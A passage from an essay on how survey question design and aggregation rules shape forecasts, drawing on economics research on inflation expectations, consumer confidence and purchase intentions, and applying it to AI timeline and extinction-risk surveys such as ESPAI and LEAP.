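Here $\sigma_0$ measures how unsure the person is of the old answer, and $\sigma_s$ how far they think the figure may be from the quantity they are forecasting. Someone might expect 6% inflation, give or take two points, and then hear that it was 2% last year. If they think last year's rate usually misses next year's by about one point, $\alpha$ is 4/5 and the new answer should be 2.8%. Consistent with this, Armantier and his co-authors found that people changed their first answer more if they had been less sure of it, or if their beliefs had been further from the facts.

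The pattern doesn't prove learning, because anchors also have more influence on people who are unsure. A better test is to show people an irrelevant number. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber did this in *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (2022). They told one group that the Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation, and another that the US population had grown by 2% over three years. The population figure changed inflation forecasts far less than the target did. If people had simply been drawn to the digit, both groups' forecasts would have changed by about the same amount.

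Asking people again later also helps show whether they learned from a number or were only pulled by it, since the effect of a stray number should fade within days, while people may remember a fact. Alberto Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia surveyed some of their respondents a second time for *Inflation Expectations, Learning, and Supermarket Prices* (2017), and part of the effect had lasted. They ran their experiments in the United States, where inflation was low, and in Argentina, where it was above 20%. Americans relied much more on the figures they were shown, probably because they had less reason to follow inflation. But even when shown the official rate, people in both countries also gave weight to their memories of supermarket prices, which were often wrong.

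So most of the change in people's answers in inflation experiments is learning. But answers also follow the ranges shown in a density forecast question, which contain no news about inflation.

### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Surveys that ask for probabilities get far too many answers of exactly 50%. *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) argues that many people who answer 50% mean "it's fifty-fifty", an everyday way of saying they have no idea, rather than an estimated probability. Fewer respondents gave this answer when they saw a scale from 0% to 100% than when they had to come up with a number themselves, so in this case showing numbers improved the answers.

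People who answer 50% may only mean that they are unsure. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has followed up some of these answers by asking whether the person thinks the chances are equal or is just unsure. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked AI researchers and the public when AI might have experiences of its own, explained beforehand that 50% means "equally likely as unlikely".

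For inflation the typical sign of not knowing is a multiple of five. Carola Binder turned this into a measure in *Measuring Uncertainty Based on Rounding* (2017). She assumed that very uncertain households answer the Michigan survey in multiples of five, and that the others answer to the nearest whole number. Someone who says 3% must then belong to the second group, but someone who says 5% could belong to either. The probability that an answer $r$, if it is a multiple of five, comes from an uncertain household is

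$$P(\text{uncertain} \mid r) = \frac{\lambda\, p_u(r)}{\lambda\, p_u(r) + (1-\lambda)\, p_c(r)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of uncertain households, $p_u(r)$ is how often they answer $r$, and $p_c(r)$ is how often the others do. With invented figures, if 40% of households are uncertain, 35% of those say 5%, and 10% of the others say 5%, then seven in ten of the answers of 5% come from uncertain households.

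Binder calculated the measure back to 1978 from existing Michigan survey answers. Uncertainty rose in recessions, and uncertain households were more reluctant to buy cars, homes and durable goods. The rounding therefore seems to reflect real doubt, not just laziness about giving exact numbers.

Nobody seems to have applied Binder's method to AI timelines, although the answers look suitable for it. ESPAI's 2023 medians in years for HLMI and FAOL were all multiples of five, including the 20 years for an even chance of HLMI. The published HLMI date of 2047 looks more exact only because it comes from a fitted curve. If most people who answered "20 years" would have accepted anything from 15 to 25, the last digit of 2047 is not meaningful.

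Rounding probably does more harm when the dates are distant. Rounding 18 years to 20 moves the date by two years, but someone who gives 100 years for a 90% chance may only mean "a very long time", and fitting a curve to the answers treats that 100 as a measurement.

ESPAI respondents who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median answer of exactly 50%. If enough of them wrote 50% because they had no idea, the median would stay there even if the others leaned slightly one way. That median strongly influences the later of the two HLMI dates that the 2023 paper combines, so the later date may be partly an artefact of people using 50% to mean "I don't know". Respondents who were asked for years instead couldn't answer this way.

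Precise numbers can carry information, however. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to coarser categories, such as those that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Researchers could run the same test on ESPAI's forecasts for narrow tasks as they resolve. If rounding them to the nearest ten years didn't make them less accurate, it would be reasonable to read HLMI dates by the decade.

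### Extinction risk in percentages and in odds

The largest effect of this kind in AI forecasting comes from a follow-up to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability that humanity will be extinct by 2100. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both were between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'.

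It then surveyed the same sample again with a different form. People read a list of about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then filled in the X in a "1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first figure is 750,000 times lower than 5%. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% risk from AI means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million risk means fewer than 300.

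The institute changed both the scale and the examples. The scale alone probably accounts for little. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people perceive a risk as higher when they see it as "1 in X" than as the equivalent percentage. Someone answering in odds might therefore give a smaller probability to express the same level of worry. But the difference was about 30 percentage points in perceived risk, far smaller than a factor of 750,000, and it seemed to shrink for very small risks.

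The examples look like the main cause. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a further test to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the institute cut the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They seem to have meant that extinction was less likely than anything else on the list, so their answers depended on which events were listed.

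Karger thinks most people can't tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million without help and that familiar cases might teach them to, so he doesn't conclude that the examples spoiled the answers. He tried teaching Rodriguez this way during the interview. She guessed the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, and the true figure is about 1 in 50,000. But lightning deaths are good evidence about sting deaths and no evidence about AI, so for extinction the examples can teach people how to use small numbers but not which one to choose.

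Grace thinks this does not undermine ESPAI, whose median respondent also puts the risk of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. She argues that someone whose estimate was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it is unlikely that all of them meant a tiny number. And if seeing examples of rare events lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about AI's social effects should give lower answers than the rest, but their answers are similar or somewhat higher.

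Her first argument is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates did what she finds implausible. Their median answer was 5% on one form and one in millions on the other. The graduates may never have had a "real estimate" to round, only a feeling of "unlikely" that they translated into whatever numbers the form used. Her other two arguments are better, and AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the public is. By the time of the interview, the institute had not given the odds version to experts or superforecasters, so nobody knew how far their answers would fall.

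This problem affects dates less. A respondent choosing between 2035 and 2080 uses numbers of ordinary size, and a list of examples is unlikely to change the answer by a factor of thousands.

### LEAP's "slow progress" scenario

Examples can also be descriptions. LEAP's first wave included three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. The average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose slow and 49% to choose moderate.

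In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and makes three-minute songs as good as a major label's. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that this was already close to human-level AI. She argued that because the question offered no slower option, it may have anchored people on a future with a lot of progress. She would have preferred a slowest scenario in which AI more or less stagnates.

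Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied that the question asked which scenario matched *best*, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He thought the panel could understand this, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Other LEAP questions cover the full range of outcomes. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, pointed out that the experts hadn't treated the slow scenario as an ambitious floor, since they gave it only 28%. But he agreed that an option for progress slower than all three might have been better.

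Bouchard rightly answered that nobody can measure a framing effect from one version of a question. The 28% could mean that experts really expected more than slow progress, or that the label and the list led them to that answer. Fox and Clemen's result suggests that people would start from a third for each of the three options. With a fourth option for stagnation, they would start from a quarter, and stagnation would probably have received some probability simply because it was listed.

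Her complaint about the content of the scenario has held up less well. The scenario said that AI would rarely produce new solutions to difficult problems in 2030, and OpenAI's mathematics results had already surpassed that by October 2026. The complaint may hold up better for household robots, since late in 2025 Metaculus forecasters did not expect ones that could do such chores until mid-2032. Even if the scenario was too slow, it could still have influenced the answers. Murphy agreed that framing always has some effect, and said that the institute was building tests of it into LEAP. The institute also agreed to add the words "best matching" to its description of the results.

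### Showing the current score

Questions about benchmarks nearly always include a current score, which forecasters need if they don't know the test. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the AI Digest's survey, which showed the best AI score at the end of 2024 beside each benchmark question, and often a human score too. Nobody seems to have tested experimentally how showing these scores affects AI forecasts, so any claim about the effect is an inference.

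One of the scores shown to respondents was out of date. They read that the best result on Cybench, a set of security competitions, was 35%, but the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the outcome was 82%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct score, they would have forecast 72%, and if they had multiplied it by the same factor, 80%. So the old figure may explain between half and nearly all of the error.

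Forecasters may treat the human score shown in a question as a ceiling. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer, the survey gave scores of 24.5% for AI and 72.4% for computer science students, and the median forecast was 60%. On RE-Bench, a machine-learning test, it gave 0.61 for AI and 1.27 for the best human result, and the median forecast was 1.1. Both forecasts lie about 74% of the way from the AI score to the human one. That may be coincidence or a reasonable guess that AI would nearly catch up, but anchoring on the human score would also produce this pattern. There is no particular reason for AI progress to slow near the human score, and on OSWorld AI reached that score by the end of the year.

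The clearest shift came from real news. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%. The new model scored about 24%, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. Most of that change must be learning from the news, but the two groups weren't random halves of one sample, and the later group saw both the news and a higher number in the question.

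An inexpensive experiment could separate the two. LEAP could show a random half of its panel the current score on a benchmark and the other half the score from six months earlier, each with its date, then ask everyone again a month later without showing any score. Most benchmark questions resolve within a year or so, so LEAP could also check which group's forecasts were more accurate.

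## Which kinds of question have given the most informative answers?

Economists have compared question types more thoroughly than AI forecasters have, because they can ask people what they will do and later check whether they did it. They ran one of the most careful of these comparisons in the 1960s, on car purchases.

### Buying plans and the chance of buying

In the early 1960s the US Census Bureau asked some 16,000 households every quarter whether they intended to buy a car or a household appliance. They could answer definitely, probably, maybe, no or don't know. The answers did not predict purchases reliably. Juster (1966) argued in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* that the question was at fault. People say they intend to buy only when they think the chance is high enough, so a household with a 40% chance of buying a car may give the same answer as one with no chance.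 The households that answer "no" make most of the purchases, and their chance of buying rises and falls over time without changing their answers.

Answers also depend on the verb in the question. Juster had made no arrangements for a family holiday the next summer but thought he would probably take one. He would have said yes if asked whether he "expected" to go, "don't know" if asked whether he "intended" to, and no if asked whether he "planned" to.

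In July 1964 the Census Bureau went back to about 800 of the households it surveyed, most of them within a few days of the usual interview. Interviewers showed them a scale from 0 to 10, with odds beside each number running from "1 in 100" to "99 in 100", and asked how likely it was that someone in the family would buy a car within 6, 12 and 24 months. In January 1965 they returned to find out who had bought one.

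| Answer in July 1964 | Share of all car purchases by January 1965 |
|---|---|
| Would definitely or probably buy within six months | 19% |
| Anything but "no" for the next six or twelve months | 52% |
| Some chance of buying within six months | 58% |
| Some chance of buying within twelve months | 73% |
| Some chance of buying within 24 months | 88% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the households saw some chance of buying within 24 months. The 300 households that had answered "no" to the buying-plans question are a better test. Of these, 180 also gave a zero chance of buying for all three periods. They bought eight cars between them, while the other 120 bought 24, a difference that the buying-plans question did not show.

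In Juster's study, the probabilities households gave for buying a car explained about 17% of the variation in which households bought one, while their buying plans explained about 9%. The plans added no explanatory power once Juster accounted for the probabilities. Even perfectly accurate probabilities would leave most of the variation unexplained, because a household with a 30% chance of buying a car either buys one or doesn't.

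The probabilities did less well for appliances, where buying plans still added some information. One possible reason is that a household with an 80% chance of buying one of four appliances may answer 80% for each of them. The answers about cars were too low. Households gave an average chance of 12% of buying a car within six months, but 17% bought one, even though a strike in the autumn had made new cars scarce. The 12-month answers predicted purchases over the next six months better than the six-month answers did. Juster concluded that people tend to buy sooner than they expect to.

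### Numbers instead of words

Most economists had lost faith in expectation surveys by the mid-1960s. The field returned to them around 1990, mainly with questions that ask for a "percent chance". *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) gives the theoretical case for these surveys. Economists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices, but the same choice fits many beliefs. A family that puts off buying a car may fear losing a job or may just like the old car, and economists can only find out which by asking.

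From June 2002 to May 2003, the Michigan survey asked both verbal questions and questions that called for a percent chance. In *How Should We Measure Consumer Confidence (Sentiment)?* (2003), Dominitz and Manski examined the answers to four of each, including two verbal questions from the sentiment index. In the 2004 version, *How Should We Measure Consumer Confidence?*, they recommended that surveys move to probabilities and ask about events that matter to people's own decisions instead of business conditions in general. They also recommended that organisers publish the results for each question and for different groups, alongside any index.

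The main advantage of asking for a probability is that researchers can check the answers against what happens. If workers on average see a 15% chance of losing their jobs within a year and 5% lose them, they were too pessimistic. Researchers can't check an answer like "bad times" this way, because it may mean a recession to one person and high petrol prices to another. Dominitz and Manski were studying how people answer, though, and their case for probabilities doesn't depend on showing that probabilities forecast spending better than the index.

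Probability questions have their own weakness, which is that an answer of "50%" is often uninformative. *What can we learn from the fifties?* estimates that at least 65% of the 50s in a US survey from 1999 to 2001 carried no information. Juster's experiment suggests a partial remedy. In a trial in a Detroit suburb, only the middle point on the scale had a number in its description, "about even chance (50-50)", and too many people chose it. When the Census Bureau put odds beside every point, the cluster disappeared.

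A more basic worry is that people have no reason to tell an interviewer what they really believe. Olivier Armantier, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested this in *Inflation Expectations and Behavior* (2015). They asked Americans what inflation they expected, then had them choose, with real money at stake, between investments with a fixed payment and investments whose payment depended on inflation. Someone who expects high inflation should demand a larger fixed payment before giving up the inflation-linked one. Most people chose roughly as their stated expectations implied. Those who didn't tended to have less education and to do worse on tests of numeracy and financial knowledge. This is good evidence that people believe the forecasts they give, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate.

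### Local jobs and national business

The Conference Board and Michigan each build an index from five verbal questions, but the Conference Board asks mostly about the respondent's own area, and Michigan asks about the country. Bram and Ludvigson tested all ten questions on data from 1968 to 1996. They started with a forecasting equation that used past spending, incomes, interest rates and share prices, then measured how many percentage points each question added to the share of spending growth it explained. A negative figure means the question made the equation worse after the penalty for extra variables.

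| Question | Survey | Total spending | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are jobs plentiful in your area now? | Conference Board | 10 | 14 |
| More or fewer jobs in your area in six months? | Conference Board | 9 | 10 |
| Better or worse business in your area in six months? | Conference Board | 9 | 10 |
| Good or bad times for the country over the next year? | Michigan | −3 | 4 |
| Good or bad times for the country over five years? | Michigan | −3 | 5 |
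| Is your family better off than a year ago? | Michigan | −3 | 2 |
| Is this a good time to buy big household items? | Michigan | −1 | 6 |

Bram and Ludvigson concluded that questions about local jobs are the most informative and questions comparing the present with the past the least. People know whether their neighbours are finding work, but they probably have only a vague idea of the national economy, mostly from the news.

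The wording may not explain all of the difference between the surveys. The Conference Board received about 3,500 replies a month and Michigan interviewed 500 people, so Michigan's figures contained more random error. But sample size can't explain differences within the Conference Board's own survey, where the question about jobs now added 10 points and the one about business conditions now added 4. Testing ten questions against five types of spending also gave 50 chances to find a pattern by luck, but the results for jobs were too strong for that to be likely.

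The finding was less stable over time. When Bram and Ludvigson forecast each quarter's total spending using only earlier data, the Conference Board index cut the typical error by 14% between 1982 and 1989 but raised it by 4% between 1990 and 1996. Even the question about future jobs, their best performer, made almost no difference in the second period. Croushore later tested both indexes on first-published data and found that neither helped significantly.

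Michigan also asks many questions that its sentiment index doesn't use. Barnes and Olivei (2013), in *The Michigan Surveys of Consumers and Consumer Spending*, reduced 42 of them to three summary measures, covering income and wealth, prices, and interest rates. The income and wealth measure followed the sentiment index closely, but the other two contained information that the index misses.

From 1987 to mid-2013, standard economic data explained 39% of the variation in the next quarter's spending growth. Adding the sentiment index raised this to 40%, and adding the three summary measures raised it to 53%. The interest rate measure usually accounted for an important part of the gain. It draws on questions such as whether this is a good time to buy a car because interest rates are low. After the 2008 crisis, government bond yields fell a long way but this measure hardly moved, probably because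 many households knew from their own applications that they still couldn't get cheap credit.

Barnes and Olivei call the gain from using survey answers modest in economic terms. They fitted their equations to the same years they were explaining, which makes any forecast look more accurate than it would on new data. In the second half of 2011, sentiment fell to recession levels while spending kept growing, and the equations that used survey answers did worse than the one without them.

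### What the better questions had in common

The cars experiment supports asking about definite events and using numerical answers. Bram and Ludvigson's results support asking about things people know at first hand, and so, in a different way, do Barnes and Olivei's. Barnes and Olivei's questions about interest rates are answered in words and name no event, so a question can be informative without being precise if people have the relevant experience.

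The evidence that a stated horizon helps is weaker. Juster gave a period in every probability question, so he couldn't test what happens without one. His longer horizons worked better than the one that matched the period over which purchases were counted. Michigan's five-year question was somewhat useful for cars, which people often buy on long loans. None of these studies looked more than five years ahead, and the dates forecast for HLMI are mostly decades away.

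Households also have an advantage over AI researchers, because a family forecasting whether it will buy a car is predicting its own decision. A researcher forecasting HLMI has to predict the work of thousands of other people and the money and computing power they will get. The economic studies can therefore show which AI questions are likely to be more informative than others, but not how informative the best of them will be.

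### Judging AI questions in the same way

| Question | Can anyone check the event? | Horizon | Do respondents know the matter at first hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark result by a given date | Yes | Usually one to five years | Some do |
| Feasibility of one task | Only after a lab has done it | Years to decades | Only in their own field |
| Progress in their own field | Hardly, because "human level" has no set test | None stated | Yes |
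| HLMI | Perhaps in hindsight | Decades | No |

Questions about benchmark results by a given date have given the most informative answers, although forecasts have often been too low even on these. Good questions can also get inconsistent answers. In the eighth LEAP wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked two questions about METR's 80% time horizon. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, which fits a doubling about every seven months. The median expert also forecast that the time horizon would reach eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so the two answers imply that each doubling after 2026 will take at least 29 months.

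Some experts may expect such a slowdown, and the two medians may come from different people. "2030" may also have sounded like a reasonable date for something impressive, and few people may have worked out what it implied. The median superforecaster said 2028, which is closer to the trend, and the median member of the public said 2037. But METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May 2026, and if that figure doubled every seven months, it would pass eight hours early in 2027.

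ESPAI's questions about single tasks describe fairly definite events, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee. But Grace and colleagues ask whether a leading lab could do the task, and outsiders learn the answer only when a lab tries. Each respondent is also asked about only four of the 39 tasks, so a specialist in speech recognition may have to forecast when a robot could fold laundry.

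First-hand knowledge is the strength of ESPAI's projection from progress in the respondent's own field. If someone has worked in a field for $n$ years and it has covered a fraction $f$ of the distance to human-level performance in that time, the same pace would finish the job in

$$\text{years left} = n \times \frac{1-f}{f}$$

At a constant pace, covering 30% of the distance in eight years leaves about 19 years to go. The median projection in the 2023 wave was also about 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

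The projection depends heavily on $f$, which is a guess. If the same researcher had said 20%, the projection would be 32 years. It also assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first. If 20 of the researcher's 30 percentage points came in the last four years, the remaining 70 would take 14 years at that pace. So the method probably overestimates the time left in most respondents' own fields, though HLMI still depends on the slowest field.

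The question is still worth keeping because researchers only have to describe what they have seen, and the forecast comes from arithmetic that anyone can redo with different assumptions. Grace's team could also ask the same people again a few years later and check whether their fields had moved as far as projected, at least by their own account.

The HLMI question does worst on these tests, although its format is good. Respondents give probabilities and years, so their answers distinguish someone who sees a 5% chance by 2040 from someone who sees a 45% chance, as Juster's scale did among households that said "no". The problem is that nobody has seen anything like the event. Juster found that people expect to buy things later than they actually do, so ESPAI's fixed-years answers, which give the later HLMI dates, may also be too late. That is only a guess, since households predicting car purchases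 may have little in common with researchers predicting machine intelligence.

Even for remote events, naming a horizon makes the answer easier to interpret. The median ESPAI respondent gave an even chance to the argument that progress will become much faster once AI does the research, which could mean many things. Grace's team also asked how likely dramatically faster technological progress was within two years of HLMI and within thirty. The medians were 20% and 80%, so the typical researcher expects the acceleration but doubts that it will come within two years.

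### Settling a question by a vote

LEAP asks respondents to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" (as quoted by Bouchard) the slow, moderate or rapid progress scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. It asks about the panel's judgment because nobody will be able to look up the answer.

The device gives the organisers a number to score, so they can reward accuracy. A panel's judgement is also likely to be better than one person's, and a panelist who would call any amount of progress rapid can still honestly predict what the others will say. Connacher Murphy defended the device on the first two grounds, but accepted that some people find it unintuitive.

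The institute reported the average expert's 23% for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance. Bouchard objected in November 2025 that the figure was a predicted vote share, not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning the election.

The two numbers are related, however. Let $p$ be the chance that progress really is rapid, $a$ the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" in that case, and $b$ the share who would choose it anyway. The expected share is then

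$$s = p\,a + (1-p)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

The same answer of 23% fits very different beliefs:

| Would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid ($a$) | Would choose "rapid" if it isn't ($b$) | Implied chance of rapid progress ($p$) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

If everyone recognises the truth, $a$ is 100%, $b$ is 0%, and the expected share equals the probability. Bouchard's example was a vote among volcanologists in 2050 on whether the volcano Eyjafjallajökull had erupted again. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should then give an expected share of 51%. But she pointed out that people may report the *most likely* share instead, which here is 100%. The wording didn't specify which to give. At least one panelist said afterwards that he had treated the question as a plain one about probability.

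The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, and Bouchard noted the change on 2 December 2025. The report now gives the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but it can't show which question people had in mind when they answered. Asking each person for both the probability of rapid progress and the expected vote would have shown how much the two differ.

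### A conditional date

The eighth wave's question about AGI is better in this respect. The Forecasting Research Institute again left the verdict to the panel, but asked for the *probability* that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The answer is the probability of a vote, not of AGI itself. A vote in the 2060s would also require the panel to still exist then, almost certainly with different members.

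The median expert's answers (80% for the vote and, if it happens, a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065) put an even chance in the later 2050s, and the date can be worked out more closely. If $G(t)$ is the chance that the vote has happened by year $t$, given that it happens before 2100, the unconditional chance is

$$F(t) = 0.8 \times G(t)$$

$G(t)$ must reach $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$ for an even chance, which is halfway between its values of 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. A straight line between those two points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. A curve with a constant conditional chance each year reaches it in 2056, so the choice of curve makes little difference here.

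The unconditional date is therefore about seven years later than the headline date. The gap grows quickly as the probability given to AGI before 2100 falls. If the median expert had put that probability at 45%, the unconditional chance of AGI would not reach 50% this century, yet the conditional median could still be 2050. Superforecasters also said 80% and gave a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional chance of AGI by 2047 is 40%.

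The sum treats two medians as one person's view, but they may come from different panelists. Suppose one panelist answers 95% and 2050, another 80% and 2080, and a third 50% and 2035. The medians are 80% and 2050, but no panelist gave both answers. The institute has every panelist's answers to both questions, so it could calculate an unconditional curve for each person and then combine the curves.

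## How should many answers be combined into one forecast?

A published survey forecast combines hundreds or thousands of individual answers using an aggregation rule. Researchers who apply different rules to the same answers can get dates decades apart. Economists have tested many of these rules on forecasts of inflation and output, which they could later check against the actual figures.

### Medians, trimmed means and "up, same or down"

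In 1906 the scientist Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition. The middle guess was within nine pounds of the true weight, and the average was also very close. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, recounts this result. Combining guesses works best when some people guess too high and others too low, because their errors then cancel.

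Michigan and the New York Fed both publish medians for household inflation expectations because a few households give very high numbers. If nine households expect 3% inflation and a tenth expects 50%, the mean is 7.7% and the median is 3%. Analysts can also use a trimmed mean, dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averaging the rest. In their review, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that trimming is useful when forecasts vary widely, but they find no agreement on whether the mean or the median is generally more accurate.

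Some surveys record only whether people expect prices to go up, stay the same or go down. In *Inflation Expectations* (1975), John Carlson and Michael Parkin showed how to turn those shares into an inflation rate, using answers to British opinion polls. They assumed that the rates people expect follow a bell curve, and that people answer "the same" if they expect a change smaller than some threshold $\delta$. If $U$ is the share answering "up" and $D$ the share answering "down", the average expected rate is

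$$\mu = \delta\,\frac{a+b}{a-b}, \qquad a = \Phi^{-1}(D), \quad b = \Phi^{-1}(1-U)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of people into a position on the standard bell curve. If 70% say "up", 20% "the same" and 10% "down", then $a$ is −1.28, $b$ is −0.52 and $\mu$ is 2.4 times the threshold. With a threshold of one percentage point, expected inflation is 2.4%.

If the shares were 75%, 10% and 15%, the balance statistic would still be 60, but the Carlson–Parkin estimate would be 4.7%. Fewer people are in the middle, which under the bell-curve assumption means expectations are more spread out. The estimate also depends on the threshold, which nobody observes. Carlson and Parkin chose the threshold so that expected inflation matched actual inflation on average over their whole period, so their method cannot show whether expectations were too high or too low on average over that period.

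### Why the simple average is hard to beat

Professional forecasters have track records, so it seems sensible to give the better ones more weight. For two unbiased forecasters, the weight on the first that minimises the average squared error is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12}}$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of their errors and $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance between them. Suppose one economist's typical error is 1.0 percentage point and the other's is 1.2, with a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the more accurate economist is 68%, and the combined forecast then has a typical error of 0.93 points. A simple average has a typical error of 0.95.

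Even perfect weights would therefore improve the forecast by only about 2%. An analyst has to estimate the weights from past errors, and any estimate below 50% or above 85% gives a worse forecast than the simple average. With these figures, they need about two dozen past forecasts before estimated weights do as well on average as equal weights. A real panel has dozens of members who join and leave, so there are many more weights to estimate and less evidence for each.

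In practice, a simple average of forecasts has repeatedly beaten weighted averages that should be more accurate in theory. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes one standard explanation, that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are.

Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tested many alternatives to the simple average on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, including trimmed means, weights based on past performance and several statistical estimates of the best weights. Few of these methods beat the simple average for output growth and unemployment. The results for inflation were better, but with so many methods tested, some were likely to beat the average by luck. After correcting for this, Genre and colleagues warned against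 assuming that the gains would last. An earlier version of the work, Kenny, Genre and colleagues' *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters* (2010), had found that the gain for inflation survived such a correction.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue instead, in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, that the usual tests can rarely detect the benefit of better weights. In one of their simulations, the optimal weight on one of two models was 25%, and they tested whether the optimal combination beat an equal split. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the difference less than half the time. By comparison, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has run about 230 rounds. Frazier and colleagues propose estimating the forecasting models and the weights together, which nobody can do when the forecasts come from people's judgement.

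Both explanations are reasons to use the simple average for surveys, since a gain that takes 1,000 observations to detect is small or unreliable over any period that matters to a forecaster. Weights are less risky when analysts restrict them. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012) found in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* that estimated weights can work even for a large panel if every weight is positive and they sum to one.

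### Three answers to the same question

When respondents give probabilities, the choice of rule for combining them matters more. If three people put the chance that HLMI will exist by a certain date at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the three answers become 0.053, 0.111 and 9. Their product is 0.0526, and its cube root is 0.375. Converting back to a probability gives 0.375/1.375, or 27%.

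The three rules respond differently when the answers become more extreme:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 90% | 35% | 10% | 27% |
| 5%, 10%, 99% | 38% | 10% | 45% |
| 5%, 10%, 99.9% | 38% | 10% | 64% |
| 0%, 10%, 90% | 33% | 10% | 0% |

Taking the mean treats each of the three people as equally likely to be right, so the outlier counts for a third. With the median, it matters only that the outlier is above the middle person, so an answer of 11% would have the same effect as 99.9%. The median is sensible if the outlier may have misread the question, but it ignores a real warning if the outlier knows something the others don't.

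The geometric mean of odds is appropriate if extreme numbers reflect strong evidence. Moving one answer from 99% to 99.9% makes its odds ten times higher and raises the group's forecast a lot. But few people are that careful with extreme probabilities. The college graduates who put extinction risk at 5% on one form and at one in millions on another clearly weren't. A single answer of 0% also reduces the group's forecast to zero, however many people disagree.

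In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean because the median respondent to the fixed-years version of the FAOL question gave a 0% chance within ten years. He found that the mean of probabilities gave roughly the same result as a geometric mean of odds with every answer kept between 10% and 90%. He considers this an extreme cap, because the survey asks people for the years in which they would give 10% and 90%.

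### ESPAI's gamma curves

ESPAI respondents give three points each, and half of them name years while the other half give probabilities. Grace and colleagues put all the answers into the same form by fitting a curve to each person's points. They use the gamma distribution, whose density is

$$f(t) = \frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}$$

where $t$ is the number of years after the survey, $k$ sets the shape of the curve, $\theta$ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. A computer searches for the $k$ and $\theta$ that bring the cumulative curve closest to the person's three points. Grace and colleagues then take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The published HLMI date of 2047 is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

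Respondents never see the curves fitted to their answers, and the curves can misrepresent their views. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Its cumulative probability also always approaches 100%, so someone who thinks HLMI may never happen still gets a curve that treats it as certain to happen eventually.

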